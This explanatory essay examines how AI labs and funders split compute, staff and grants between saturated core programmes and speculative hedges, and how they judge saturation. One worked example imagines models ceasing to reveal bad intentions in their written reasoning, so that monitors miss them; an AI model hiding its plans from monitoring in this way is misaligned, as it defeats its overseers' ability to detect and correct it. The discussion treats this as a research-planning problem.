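# How AI labs and funders divide research budgets between saturated programmes and speculative hedges, and how they decide what to cut

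## What is being divided, and what do "saturated" and "speculative" mean?

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have more research ideas than they can pursue, and so do the foundations and government agencies that pay for AI research elsewhere. They divide their resources among programmes. A programme is a line of research with its own people, budget and aim, which someone can expand, shrink or close. A lab or funder's programmes make up its research portfolio. Most portfolios have a core programme, which the lab or funder mainly relies on for success. Dividing resources is hard because the core programme usually has plenty already, while the alternatives are unproven and most won't work.

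The problem is much the same for capabilities research and safety research. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to keep them from doing harm, and includes alignment, the attempt to make a system pursue what people intend.

In a lab, the heads of research decide. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described a spreadsheet of about 300 projects that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank every one to two months. By mid-2026, Chen said in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), they were tying three to five big bets from each part of the research organisation into the main plan and leaving managers a pool of compute to use as they saw fit. In a foundation, the decision falls largely to grantmakers, the staff who investigate proposals and sometimes recruit people to start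 new projects. Programme directors do a similar job at public funders such as the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

Success is easier to recognise in capabilities work than in safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the goal of much of the company's research as integrating a new improvement into one of its core models, and an improvement either makes it into the training run or doesn't. Success in safety research is mostly harm that does not happen, often in systems that nobody has built yet, so funders have to judge it by proxies, such as whether a monitoring method catches misbehaviour that testers planted. The two kinds of success can also depend on each other. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck on AI progress in general.

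### The four resources

A research budget consists of money, researchers, compute (time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models) and senior people's attention. Money can buy the other three, but their supply is limited. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in June 2026 that there "just is not going to be enough compute in the world" to meet demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*.

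A lab can quickly reassign compute it already has. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the chips allocated to one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59.2 percent. Increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Senior researchers' attention is much harder to reassign. MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety work, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality drops, even when there is money to hire more.

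A shortage of one resource can make more of another useless. Suppose an experiment needs one researcher and ten chips. A team of ten researchers with fifty chips can run five experiments at a time. Hiring more researchers would not increase that number, but ten more chips would allow a sixth experiment. Economists call inputs like these perfect complements. Inputs that can replace each other are substitutes, and a shortage of one matters much less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, compute for experiments, compute for training and data as candidate bottlenecks. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also named the time that experiments take to run, which no budget can fully eliminate.

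OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems smarter than people, seems to have had researchers but too few chips. Sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received close to the 20 percent of OpenAI's compute that the company had promised it, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra compute between quarterly budget meetings.

How far compute and researchers can replace each other is an unsettled empirical question. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, wrote research effort F as a function of research compute K and labour L:

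F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight of compute relative to labour, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. They are perfect complements when σ = 0, as in the chip example, and substitutes when σ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to staff by about σ percent.

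That gave a σ of about 2.6, so a lab short of compute could make up for it with more people, who would design and choose experiments more carefully. But larger models need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to about −0.1, statistically no different from zero, which would mean the extra people add nothing. Neither estimate is very reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and lacked data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier experiments a lab could run, which the second estimate depends on.

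Their data also stop before AI agents did much of the work. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on them. A lab can now turn compute into labour directly, at least for well-specified tasks. Compute is harder to turn into judgement. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents produced, and a person had needed to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that as execution gets cheap, the returns to senior researchers who can turn a vague worry into a precise question rise sharply. If that is right, senior attention will be the scarce resource in more and more programmes.

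### Marginal and average return

If a programme's hundred researchers produce 50 useful results a year, the average return is 0.5 results per researcher. The marginal return is what the next unit of a resource adds. If one more researcher would bring the total to 50.1, the marginal return is 0.1, a fifth of the average. Hiring that researcher barely lowers the average, from 0.5 to 0.496, so a manager who watches only the average will see a healthy programme and keep hiring.

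The marginal return can stay below the average return over a long range. If output grows in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.2, the marginal return is a fifth of the average at any programme size. If the first 100 researchers produced fifty results a year, doubling the staff to 200 would add about seven a year.

A smaller programme might have ten researchers who average 0.3 results each, and an eleventh would probably add 0.2. Its record looks worse, but it is the better place for a new hire. People who praise a programme's achievements are nearly always describing the average, while the person dividing next year's budget needs the marginal figure, which nobody observes directly.

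### Saturation

A research area is saturated when further resources add little to it, whatever it has achieved or still could. The definition concerns the marginal return only. (People in AI also call a benchmark saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer tells them apart. That is a fact about the test. Research on the skill it measures may have a long way to go.)

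A saturated area differs from a solved problem in that there may be a great deal left to find, but extra people can't get at it, perhaps because everyone is waiting for a new idea or a better instrument. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso explains leaving an AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, since current strategies would be enough. The article disagrees, arguing that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. If Garriga-Alonso is right, another alignment researcher adds little. Even if the article is right, how much another researcher adds depends on whether there are good questions nobody has taken and whether anybody has time to supervise.

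A failed approach yields little for the first researcher as well as the hundredth, so closing it loses almost nothing. In the programme with fifty results a year, the early researchers did well, which may be why the newest one finds so little to do. Closing that programme because the next hire would add only 0.1 to the total would lose the fifty results it already produces each year.

Fashion is also a poor guide to marginal return. Chen recalled that reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem before it answers, was "a very unpopular bet" when OpenAI made it. The existing method, training on huge amounts of text and then refining the result, was working so well that people asked why anyone would invest in something else. The bet led to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and reasoning is now standard. An unpopular field can therefore have a very high marginal return,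 but it can also have a low one, and research heads tend not to mention the bets that deserved to be unpopular. Academics long dismissed alignment itself as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger of the University of Montreal, quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, but their opinion didn't show how much one more researcher would have found there.

A budget has several parts, so an area can be saturated with one resource and short of another. Labour saturation means that another researcher adds little. Fortune's sources said that the Superalignment team's requests for chips were being turned down. If they are right, the team was probably saturated with labour, because a new researcher would mostly have waited for compute, while more compute would have let the existing researchers do more work.

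Capital saturation means that more money or compute adds little. Staff at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, described something close to it in a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. They expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants that year from their main funding partner, and they expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. They wrote that with one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

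Anyone writing a recruitment post has good reason to stress a shortage of recruits, and readers pushed back. One commenter named five organisations that could put an extra $10 million to good use. Another estimated that there were roughly 28 full-time safety workers per grantmaker, which does not suggest an overload. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some organisations could spend more money productively but not well enough to clear the foundation's bar "on the current margin", and that others were waiting for someone to investigate them. If the remaining projects fall below a sensible bar, the area is short of good uses for money, but if they are waiting to be investigated, one funder is short of staff, and another with time to spare could place the same money well.

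### Speculative projects and hedges

A speculative project, or long shot, has a small chance of a large payoff. Funders usually justify such projects by their expected value, which is the payoff multiplied by its probability. A 5 percent chance of a result worth 100 has an expected value of 5, which is higher than the 3.6 expected from a 90 percent chance of a result worth 4. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote in 2016 that it was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. Coefficient Giving still expects a few successes to produce a disproportionate share of the good, but it doesn't seek risk for its own sake and also funds organisations with long records.

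Governments tend to speak of high-risk, high-reward research. *Quantitative indicators for high-risk/high-reward research* (Machado, 2021), written for the OECD, characterises it as more basic, more general and more novel than other research. These traits are easier to look for than a probability of success, but they aren't the same thing, since plenty of novel projects are quite likely to work.

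A hedge is a project that, if the core programme fails, is more likely to produce useful results than extra spending on that programme would be. This doesn't depend on how likely the project is to succeed overall, so a hedge can have a good chance of success, and not every long shot is a hedge.

Imagine a safety team whose core programme is reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, in order to catch bad intentions. Pachocki has warned that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", as Kahn reported. Say there is a 40 percent chance that it fails because models stop revealing their intentions in the text, and that in those cases extra spending on the method would have a 2 percent chance of rescuing it. The team is considering three other projects (all the numbers are invented):

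| Project | Chance of success if the core programme works | Chance of success if it fails | Overall chance | Long shot? | Hedge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An automated reader that catches every hidden plan in written reasoning | 10% | 0% | 6% | Yes | No |
| Strict limits on what AI agents can access | 70% | 70% | 70% | No | Yes |
| A method for reading intentions from a model's internal activity | 5% | 5% | 5% | Yes | Yes |

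The automated reader is daring, but it relies on the same assumption as the core programme, that the text reveals the plan. If that assumption is false, both will fail. This correlated failure is easy to miss when a project looks new and risky enough to feel like diversification. Access limits are fairly ordinary security engineering, and they protect the team when monitoring fails. Reading a model's internal activity will probably not work, but its 5 percent chance of success is higher than the 2 percent chance from more of the same. Whether either hedge is worth its cost also depends on how much good it would do if it succeeded.

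The labels also depend on whose portfolio it is. If a lab already relied mainly on reading internal activity, another project of that kind would add to its core programme, and reading the written reasoning might be the hedge.

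## How do AI labs and funders divide their research budgets now?

Labs rarely publish how they divide their research budgets. Outsiders mostly work from accounts that companies prepare for investors, press reports about those accounts, and interviews with heads of research. The accounts divide spending by activity, such as training a model or running it for customers, so outsiders have to infer what share goes to speculative projects rather than to a lab's core programme.

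### Compute and staff

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, worked out how three companies spent their money in 2025. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are small Chinese labs that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. In the table, R&D compute is chip time used for research and development, and inference compute is chip time used to run finished models for users.

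| | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (first nine months of 2025) | Z.ai (first half of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | counted under "other" | 15% | 23% |
| Other | 30% | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column is the least certain. Epoch AI built it from press reports of the company's projections in December 2025. Epoch treated the reported $4.1 billion of training costs as R&D compute and calculated inference costs from a reported profit margin.

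R&D compute cost MiniMax about three times as much as its entire staff, including people who do no research, and cost Z.ai two and a half times as much. Companies like these divide their research budgets mostly by allocating compute. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, Chen says OpenAI communicates priorities to its researchers partly "through the way that we allocate compute".

### The final training run

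The final training run is the one that produces the model a company releases. Before it, researchers run experiments at smaller sizes, generate artificial training data, and train models that nobody outside will ever use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of the R&D compute bill the final runs take:

| | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
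|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The total for the two Chinese labs comes from their stock market filings. Z.ai's figure covers only fees paid to outside computing services. It leaves out any research run on the company's own hardware, so the true share may be lower than 12.3 percent.

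OpenAI's total took more guesswork. Epoch AI used press reports that the company had recorded $3 billion of training compute for 2024, plus $1 billion of research compute whose cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which would put the research compute bought in 2024 at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. If it meant three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs would fall to 8 percent. The reports were also based on documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were a forecast.

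For the other half of the calculation, Denain and Wu took the models that each company released in a period starting one quarter after the spending period, because companies pay for a model's development months before its release. They then estimated what each final run cost, in most cases from the number of arithmetic operations it needed:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

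Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. An Nvidia H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 25 percent utilisation, training a model that needs 10^24 operations on these chips takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which costs $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Denain and Wu didn't know the real utilisation or prices, so for ordinary training they assumed a utilisation of roughly 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. In the example, those ranges allow any cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values, each time using the same utilisation and price for every model. This was cautious, because with separate values for each model the errors would partly have cancelled out, making the result look more precise than it is. Their assumptions about reinforcement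 learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks, are less clear, because the article gives a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix.

Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three shares are wide. For MiniMax, much of the uncertainty comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This underestimates the share for the rest of the company, because the R&D bill still includes the Hailuo experiments.

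For OpenAI, the biggest unknown is the cost of training GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated it from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price of a chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion, or between 3 and 24 percent of the year's R&D compute. Neither extreme is likely, since three separate guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction, but I would still treat the 9.6 percent figure as approximate.

 

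None of this changes the conclusion that final runs take a minority of the compute bill. But that conclusion is about money, and the split of computing work may differ. Chips running experiments sit idle more often, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them, while engineers work hard to keep a final run busy. If experiments at OpenAI achieved half the utilisation of final runs, the 9.6 percent of spending that went to final runs would have bought about 17.5 percent of the operations.

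Denain and Wu also wondered whether labs behind the frontier spend relatively less on experiments because they can copy what works elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### Why the rest is not speculative research

Most of the 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that looks like exploration could have gone to the core programme. Before a company commits tens of thousands of chips to a run lasting months, it tests the same recipe on smaller models to check that nothing breaks as the size goes up. Epoch AI calls these derisking runs, and they involve little speculation. Generating training data for the next model is also routine work on the core programme. A test of an entirely new way to train models would be speculative, but it is counted in the same total.

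Some speculative work is also counted under final training runs. OpenAI's work on reasoning, one of its most important speculative bets, led to released models, so the final runs for those models are included in the 9.6 percent. They make up a small part of it, because Epoch AI assumed that training each model took between 1 and 30 percent of the compute of the model it was built on. The experiments behind them are included in the other 90 percent or so.

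Chen said in December 2025 that more compute goes into exploration, by which he meant the search for the next paradigm, than into "training the actual artifact". This gives only a lower bound on exploration's share. If final runs still took about a tenth of R&D compute, exploration might take only slightly more than a tenth, and the remaining four-fifths could all be ordinary development.

### How OpenAI chooses

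Chen and Pachocki rank about 300 projects every one to two months. The research staff numbers about 500, so the average project has fewer than two people. Chen said that they try to understand each project deeply, but even half an hour on each would take 150 hours, nearly four working weeks. They presumably rely a good deal on what managers and project leads tell them, and those people want chips. Chen said that researchers get "very creative" in trying to make backroom deals for chips.

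He described keeping the "core roadmap" in focus during the ranking, and said the hardest decisions are about projects that OpenAI can't fund for now. That could hurt hedges, which will look weak to anyone who ranks projects by what they add to the roadmap. Chen would probably answer that OpenAI looks for new paradigms as part of the roadmap, as it did with reasoning. But reasoning had the support of Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Chen recalled in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* that it still took a lot of steering to persuade the company, so a hedge without a senior sponsor would have a harder time.

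By June 2026, Chen was talking more about focus. He named three main research units, which cover pre-training (giving a model broad knowledge), reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training (refining the model's behaviour). Each would contribute three to five bets to the main plan, for a total of nine to fifteen. He said the high-level plan should stay stable, but the order of the work and the resources for each part can change. He also said each round of compute allocation is a chance to check whether chips and people are in the right places.

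Managers can use their own pools of compute to get first results for an idea that nobody at the top favours, or to adjust the allocations from above. Chen said that several parts of the roadmap began with a researcher who had strong conviction and came back with evidence. He didn't say how large the pools are, though their size would be a better indicator of OpenAI's willingness to back long shots than the number of projects on the spreadsheet.

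In December, Chen's interviewer suggested that research tends to shrink as a company takes on products to maintain. Chen replied that OpenAI is still "a pure AI research company" at its core, and that whoever wins at research can easily create value. OpenAI was competing hard with Meta for staff at the time, which gave him a strong incentive to say this.

### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

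Anthropic published better figures in October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as in the same period a year earlier.

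Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's compute went to serving customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculated from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent of compute spending in that half-year, or about $6.5 billion, therefore went to other uses.

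That "something else" includes research and model development, but also free use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and use by the company's own staff. Research's share could therefore be well below 73 percent. Internal use is especially hard to classify now that AI agents do much of the research, because it includes both agents writing code for experiments, which is research, and agents drafting sales emails, which isn't.

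OpenAI seems to have moved in the other direction. Gan cites estimates that R&D fell from about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. The two companies' figures count different things, so the comparison is rough.

The filing describes Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company can direct to research, customers or internal use. It also states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. When demand exceeds capacity, chips for a new research project have to come from customers or another project.

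Gan asks whether a lab that has to do more safety research should take the chips from customers or from capabilities research. Taking them from customers worsens service now, while taking them from capabilities research delays both better models and the date when the lab can switch its research chips to serving customers. In Gan's baseline scenario, the speed of research grows with the square root of its compute, so a larger research programme loses less time for each chip it gives up. Moving one percentage point of the lab's compute out of capabilities research delays the work by 0.11 months if research has half of all compute, and by 0.09 months if it has 65 percent.

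The answer changes at about 64 percent. Above that threshold, capabilities research is the cheaper source even if customers could immediately use every chip freed from research. Anthropic's 62 percent for 2025 is just below the threshold and its 73 percent for 2026 is above it, but free users and internal use could account for the difference. The threshold also depends on how much customers value extra service, which Gan assumed rather than measured.

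These are shares of a fast-growing total. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If spending quadruples in a year, a programme whose compute budget stays flat falls to a quarter of its former share, even if nobody decided to cut it.

### Safety research inside the labs

Anthropic also estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20, and that AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes compute allocation as one of three public measures of AI progress.

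The six percent is a share of compute, so it isn't directly comparable to the third of AI R&D budgets that Bengio and colleagues called for in 2024, in a proposal that Gan cites. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reported Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so the figure doesn't measure the company's total safety effort. The caveat is reasonable, since a team that studies small models may have all the chips it can use. But OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly asked for more chips and didn't get them, so a low share can also mean that a lab is turning down good requests.

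The figure also covers a single week, and a large training run starting or ending could change it a lot. It also depends on what counts as safety, so two labs with identical projects could report quite different safety shares. OpenAI, for example, puts alignment and post-training in the same unit, with good reason, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful.

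### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had already secured, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. This is still the best-known promise of its kind. Fortune reported that the Superalignment team, which was supposed to lead the work, never got close to that share. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the pledged share of its compute would soon have shrunk. The 20 percent applied to the compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and Josh You estimates that the company's compute spending triples every year. If its stock of compute grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be 7 percent of the total after one year, 2 percent after two and less than 1 percent after three. The pledge could also be read as a smaller commitment, with that fifth spread over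 the four years instead of set aside for the whole period. A pledge of a share of each year's compute would have grown with the company, and outsiders could have checked it more easily if OpenAI had also published the total.

### Philanthropic and government money

Coefficient Giving has the largest known budget outside the labs. Its staff expected to direct roughly $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. In 2022, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it spent about $73 million on AI safety. The figures aren't quite comparable, because AI grants can include policy work and training for new people as well as research, but the growth is very large by any definition.

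The labs' own spending may now be just as large. If R&D took between half and three-quarters of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026, and the week in July was typical, safety work used $300 million to $450 million of compute in those three months. At that rate, a year of safety compute alone would cost more than Coefficient Giving's whole AI budget. This very rough calculation suggests that funders should pay close attention to what the labs already do when choosing what to support.

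Philanthropic money is hard to divide by research area. Many of Open Philanthropy's larger safety grants in 2022 were for general support, which lets the recipient choose the research. These included $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center. Counting grants by topic would also give a poor picture of where the money went, because grant sizes vary widely. Up to 2023, Open Philanthropy's average safety grant was $1.7 million and its median was $265,000.

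Smaller funders can back people whom a large foundation wouldn't have time to investigate. The median safety grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small groups, was only $23,000. But about 40 percent of that fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, as did $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024. Adding up the funders' budgets therefore counts some money twice, and a researcher with several possible funders may depend on one donor more than it appears.

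## How can one tell that a research area is saturated?

Nobody can observe marginal returns directly, so labs and funders have to rely on signs of saturation. The most common signs are easy to notice but hard to interpret, because most of them also appear in areas where more resources would still help.

### Independent groups reach the same result

If two groups keep making the same discoveries independently, there may be few left within reach. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next.

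Suppose two safety teams each produce 20 results in a year, and 10 of them are the same. The second team found half of what the first team found. If it was equally likely to find any result within reach, its 20 results are about half of all those within reach, so the total is about 40. Together the teams have found 30, so about 10 remain. With an overlap of only 2, the same calculation gives a total of about 200, with about 162 still to find.

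The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that teams choose their questions at random. Researchers with the same training and tools start with the same obvious questions, which makes the pool of questions look smaller than it is. Labs that keep their methods secret will also rediscover each other's work, even when there is much else to do. And a new tool often leads to many duplicate discoveries just after it makes them possible, when an extra researcher may add the most.

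### Newcomers take on small variations

A newcomer to a crowded area may end up running a known method on a slightly different model. The best large-scale evidence for this effect of crowding comes from academic science. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014. It divided the papers into 241 subjects and compared the years when a subject produced few papers with the years when it produced many.

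They used a measure of disruption that is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. The table shows their estimates of the share of papers that rank in the top 5 percent on this measure. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Papers in the field that year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive | Gain per 1,000 extra papers |
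|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 | – |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 | 2.7 |

Large fields still produce more disruptive papers in total, but each extra paper adds very little. Between the last two rows, the average share in the second column falls by a factor of 6, while the marginal figure falls by a factor of 11.

The estimates come from comparing different fields and years, so they don't prove that adding papers to a given field would have this effect. Large fields tend to be old, and an old field may have settled on a few fruitful ideas that then attracted more people. Chu and Evans address this explanation in their supplementary analysis and report that field size still matters after allowing for the passage of time, but they say they can't rule out other causes.

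A larger difficulty is that citations measure attention. Chu and Evans found that the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers is only weakly correlated from one year to the next in a field with 1,000 papers a year (0.25), but strongly correlated in a field with 100,000 (0.74). They suggest that overloaded readers judge new work by its relation to famous papers, and that when too many new ideas arrive at once, none of them gets enough attention to spread. If so, large fields may have plenty of new ideas that go unnoticed, and a good editor who picked them out might add a lot even though another author would add little.

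A field can also keep progressing while its most-cited papers stay the same. The most-cited article in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans admit that the field is hard to call stagnant.

Small variations can also be valuable. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains in AI models to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to put in the training data. A research head who rejected such projects for lack of novelty could miss improvements to the next model.

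### Output per researcher falls

In the best-known study of falling research productivity, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They looked for cases where they could measure both growth and research effort, including industries, products and firms.

Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the pace of doubling has stayed roughly the same, productivity per researcher has fallen by a factor of about 18. They found declines in research productivity in both broad and narrow case studies. According to the science blog Nintil, a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund found the same pattern outside the United States.

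How bad this looks depends on how output is measured. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the study, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Doubling the number of components on a chip from 1,000 adds a thousand, while doubling it from one billion adds a billion. If the later doubling takes 18 times as many researchers, each still adds about 56,000 times as many components. Neither measure gives the value of the research, which is what matters for a budget. Chip companies kept paying for more researchers, presumably because the next doubling was still worth the cost.

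Falling productivity also has two possible causes, which a simple formula can separate:

growth rate = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is the number of researchers, A is the level the field has reached, and a is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the field advances, and the exponent λ measures crowding. If λ is 1, researchers don't get in each other's way, and the newest one adds as much as the average one. If λ is 0.2, the newest one adds a fifth as much as the average one.

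Output per researcher can fall 18-fold whether λ is 1 or 0.2, but the right staffing decision is very different. Halving the staff halves growth if λ is 1, but reduces it by only 13 percent if λ is 0.2. A research head therefore can't use a long decline in output per researcher to decide whether to move people elsewhere. Sudden changes in staffing are more informative. If a team loses half its people for reasons unrelated to its prospects and its output hardly drops, the team was probably crowded.

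### Applications near the funding line get weaker

A funder that ranks applications and pays for them from the top down can identify its marginal projects, the ones closest to the funding line. If these look much weaker than the marginal projects of three years ago, extra money will probably buy less. But this comparison relies only on reviewers' predictions, and the funder can also check what the funded projects achieved.

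Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, compared applicants just above and just below the funding line at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). These two groups have nearly the same scores, so a difference in what they publish afterwards should come mostly from the money. The data covered all applications for the NIH's standard research grants from 1980 to 2000.

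Some applicants below the funding line get a grant, and some above it don't. Studies of this kind correct for that by dividing the difference in output by the difference in the chance of funding. Suppose 80 percent of applicants just above the line and 20 percent of those just below it got grants, and the first group published 0.6 more papers on average. Dividing those 0.6 papers by the 0.6 difference in the chance of funding would give an effect of one paper per grant.

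Jacob and Lefgren also found that a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. This implies that similar applicants without the grant published about 14 papers in that time.

Jacob and Lefgren say their result, $1.7 million in NIH grants per additional paper, fits a competitive market for research funding, in which a scientist who loses an NIH grant finds money elsewhere. In that case the grant did pay for research, but the research would have been funded anyway. The grant also freed the other funder's money for another scientist, whose papers the comparison doesn't count. The study measures a grant's effect on the applicant, which can be far smaller than its effect on the field, so the high cost per paper doesn't establish that biomedical research is saturated.

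A funder can better judge whether an area is saturated by checking what happened to the projects it rejected. If most of them found money elsewhere and went ahead, the area has plenty of funders. If promising ones were abandoned, the area is short of money, even if funded and rejected applicants differ little in what they publish.

The terms of a grant can also cause weak results. *Project Selection in NIH* (2014) cites a finding by Azoulay and colleagues that scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, produced high-impact articles at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists. A funder that gets disappointing results from good people should probably examine its own rules before deciding that the area is saturated.

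### Pay rises and grants go unspent

When money enters an area faster than people do, employers bid against each other for the same staff, and an extra researcher costs much more than their salary. If an area has 100 researchers who each earn $200,000, employers might have to offer $220,000 to attract ten more, and they would soon have to pay everyone the same. The total wage bill would rise from $20 million to $24.2 million, so each new researcher would cost employers as a group $420,000. If the new researchers also add little output, the area is close to saturated with capital.

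Pay can rise for reasons unrelated to the area, though. AI safety organisations hire people whom the labs also want, so a bidding war between OpenAI and Meta could raise safety salaries even if safety research had no new money. Pay also changes faster than the supply of researchers, because training them takes years. High salaries may persuade people to start.

Unspent grants are even harder to interpret. An organisation might have money left over because it can't find good people or projects, but it might also be waiting for chips or keeping a reserve in case its main donor leaves. Spending the full budget is no more reliable as a sign that good projects remain, since almost any AI team can do that by running larger experiments. A funder learns more by asking what the grantee would do with another 20 percent and which current projects it would drop if it lost 20 percent. If the grantee has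 a good answer about what to drop but a vague one about what to add, more money would probably achieve little.

### Crowded fields can contain empty subfields

All these signs depend on where someone draws the boundary of the area. Genetics is a very large field, and a funder who looked only at the number of geneticists would miss the genes that few of them study. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that scientists neglect even highly promising genes that they could study with current technology. It lists possible reasons why research stays on familiar genes, including existing knowledge, the availability of laboratory materials, grant support and the career prospects of junior researchers.

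AI safety has a similar pattern. In *Pick your contrarianism at the right level of abstraction*, Nottingham recalls that among participants in the 2024 training programme ARENA, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seemed to be the most popular field in AI safety. The most popular topic within it seemed to be sparse autoencoders, a method that breaks up a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to label. Nottingham avoided the whole field because of its popularity. Others went into interpretability but avoided ordinary autoencoder projects, and that choice looks better now that Google DeepMind has retreated from the method.

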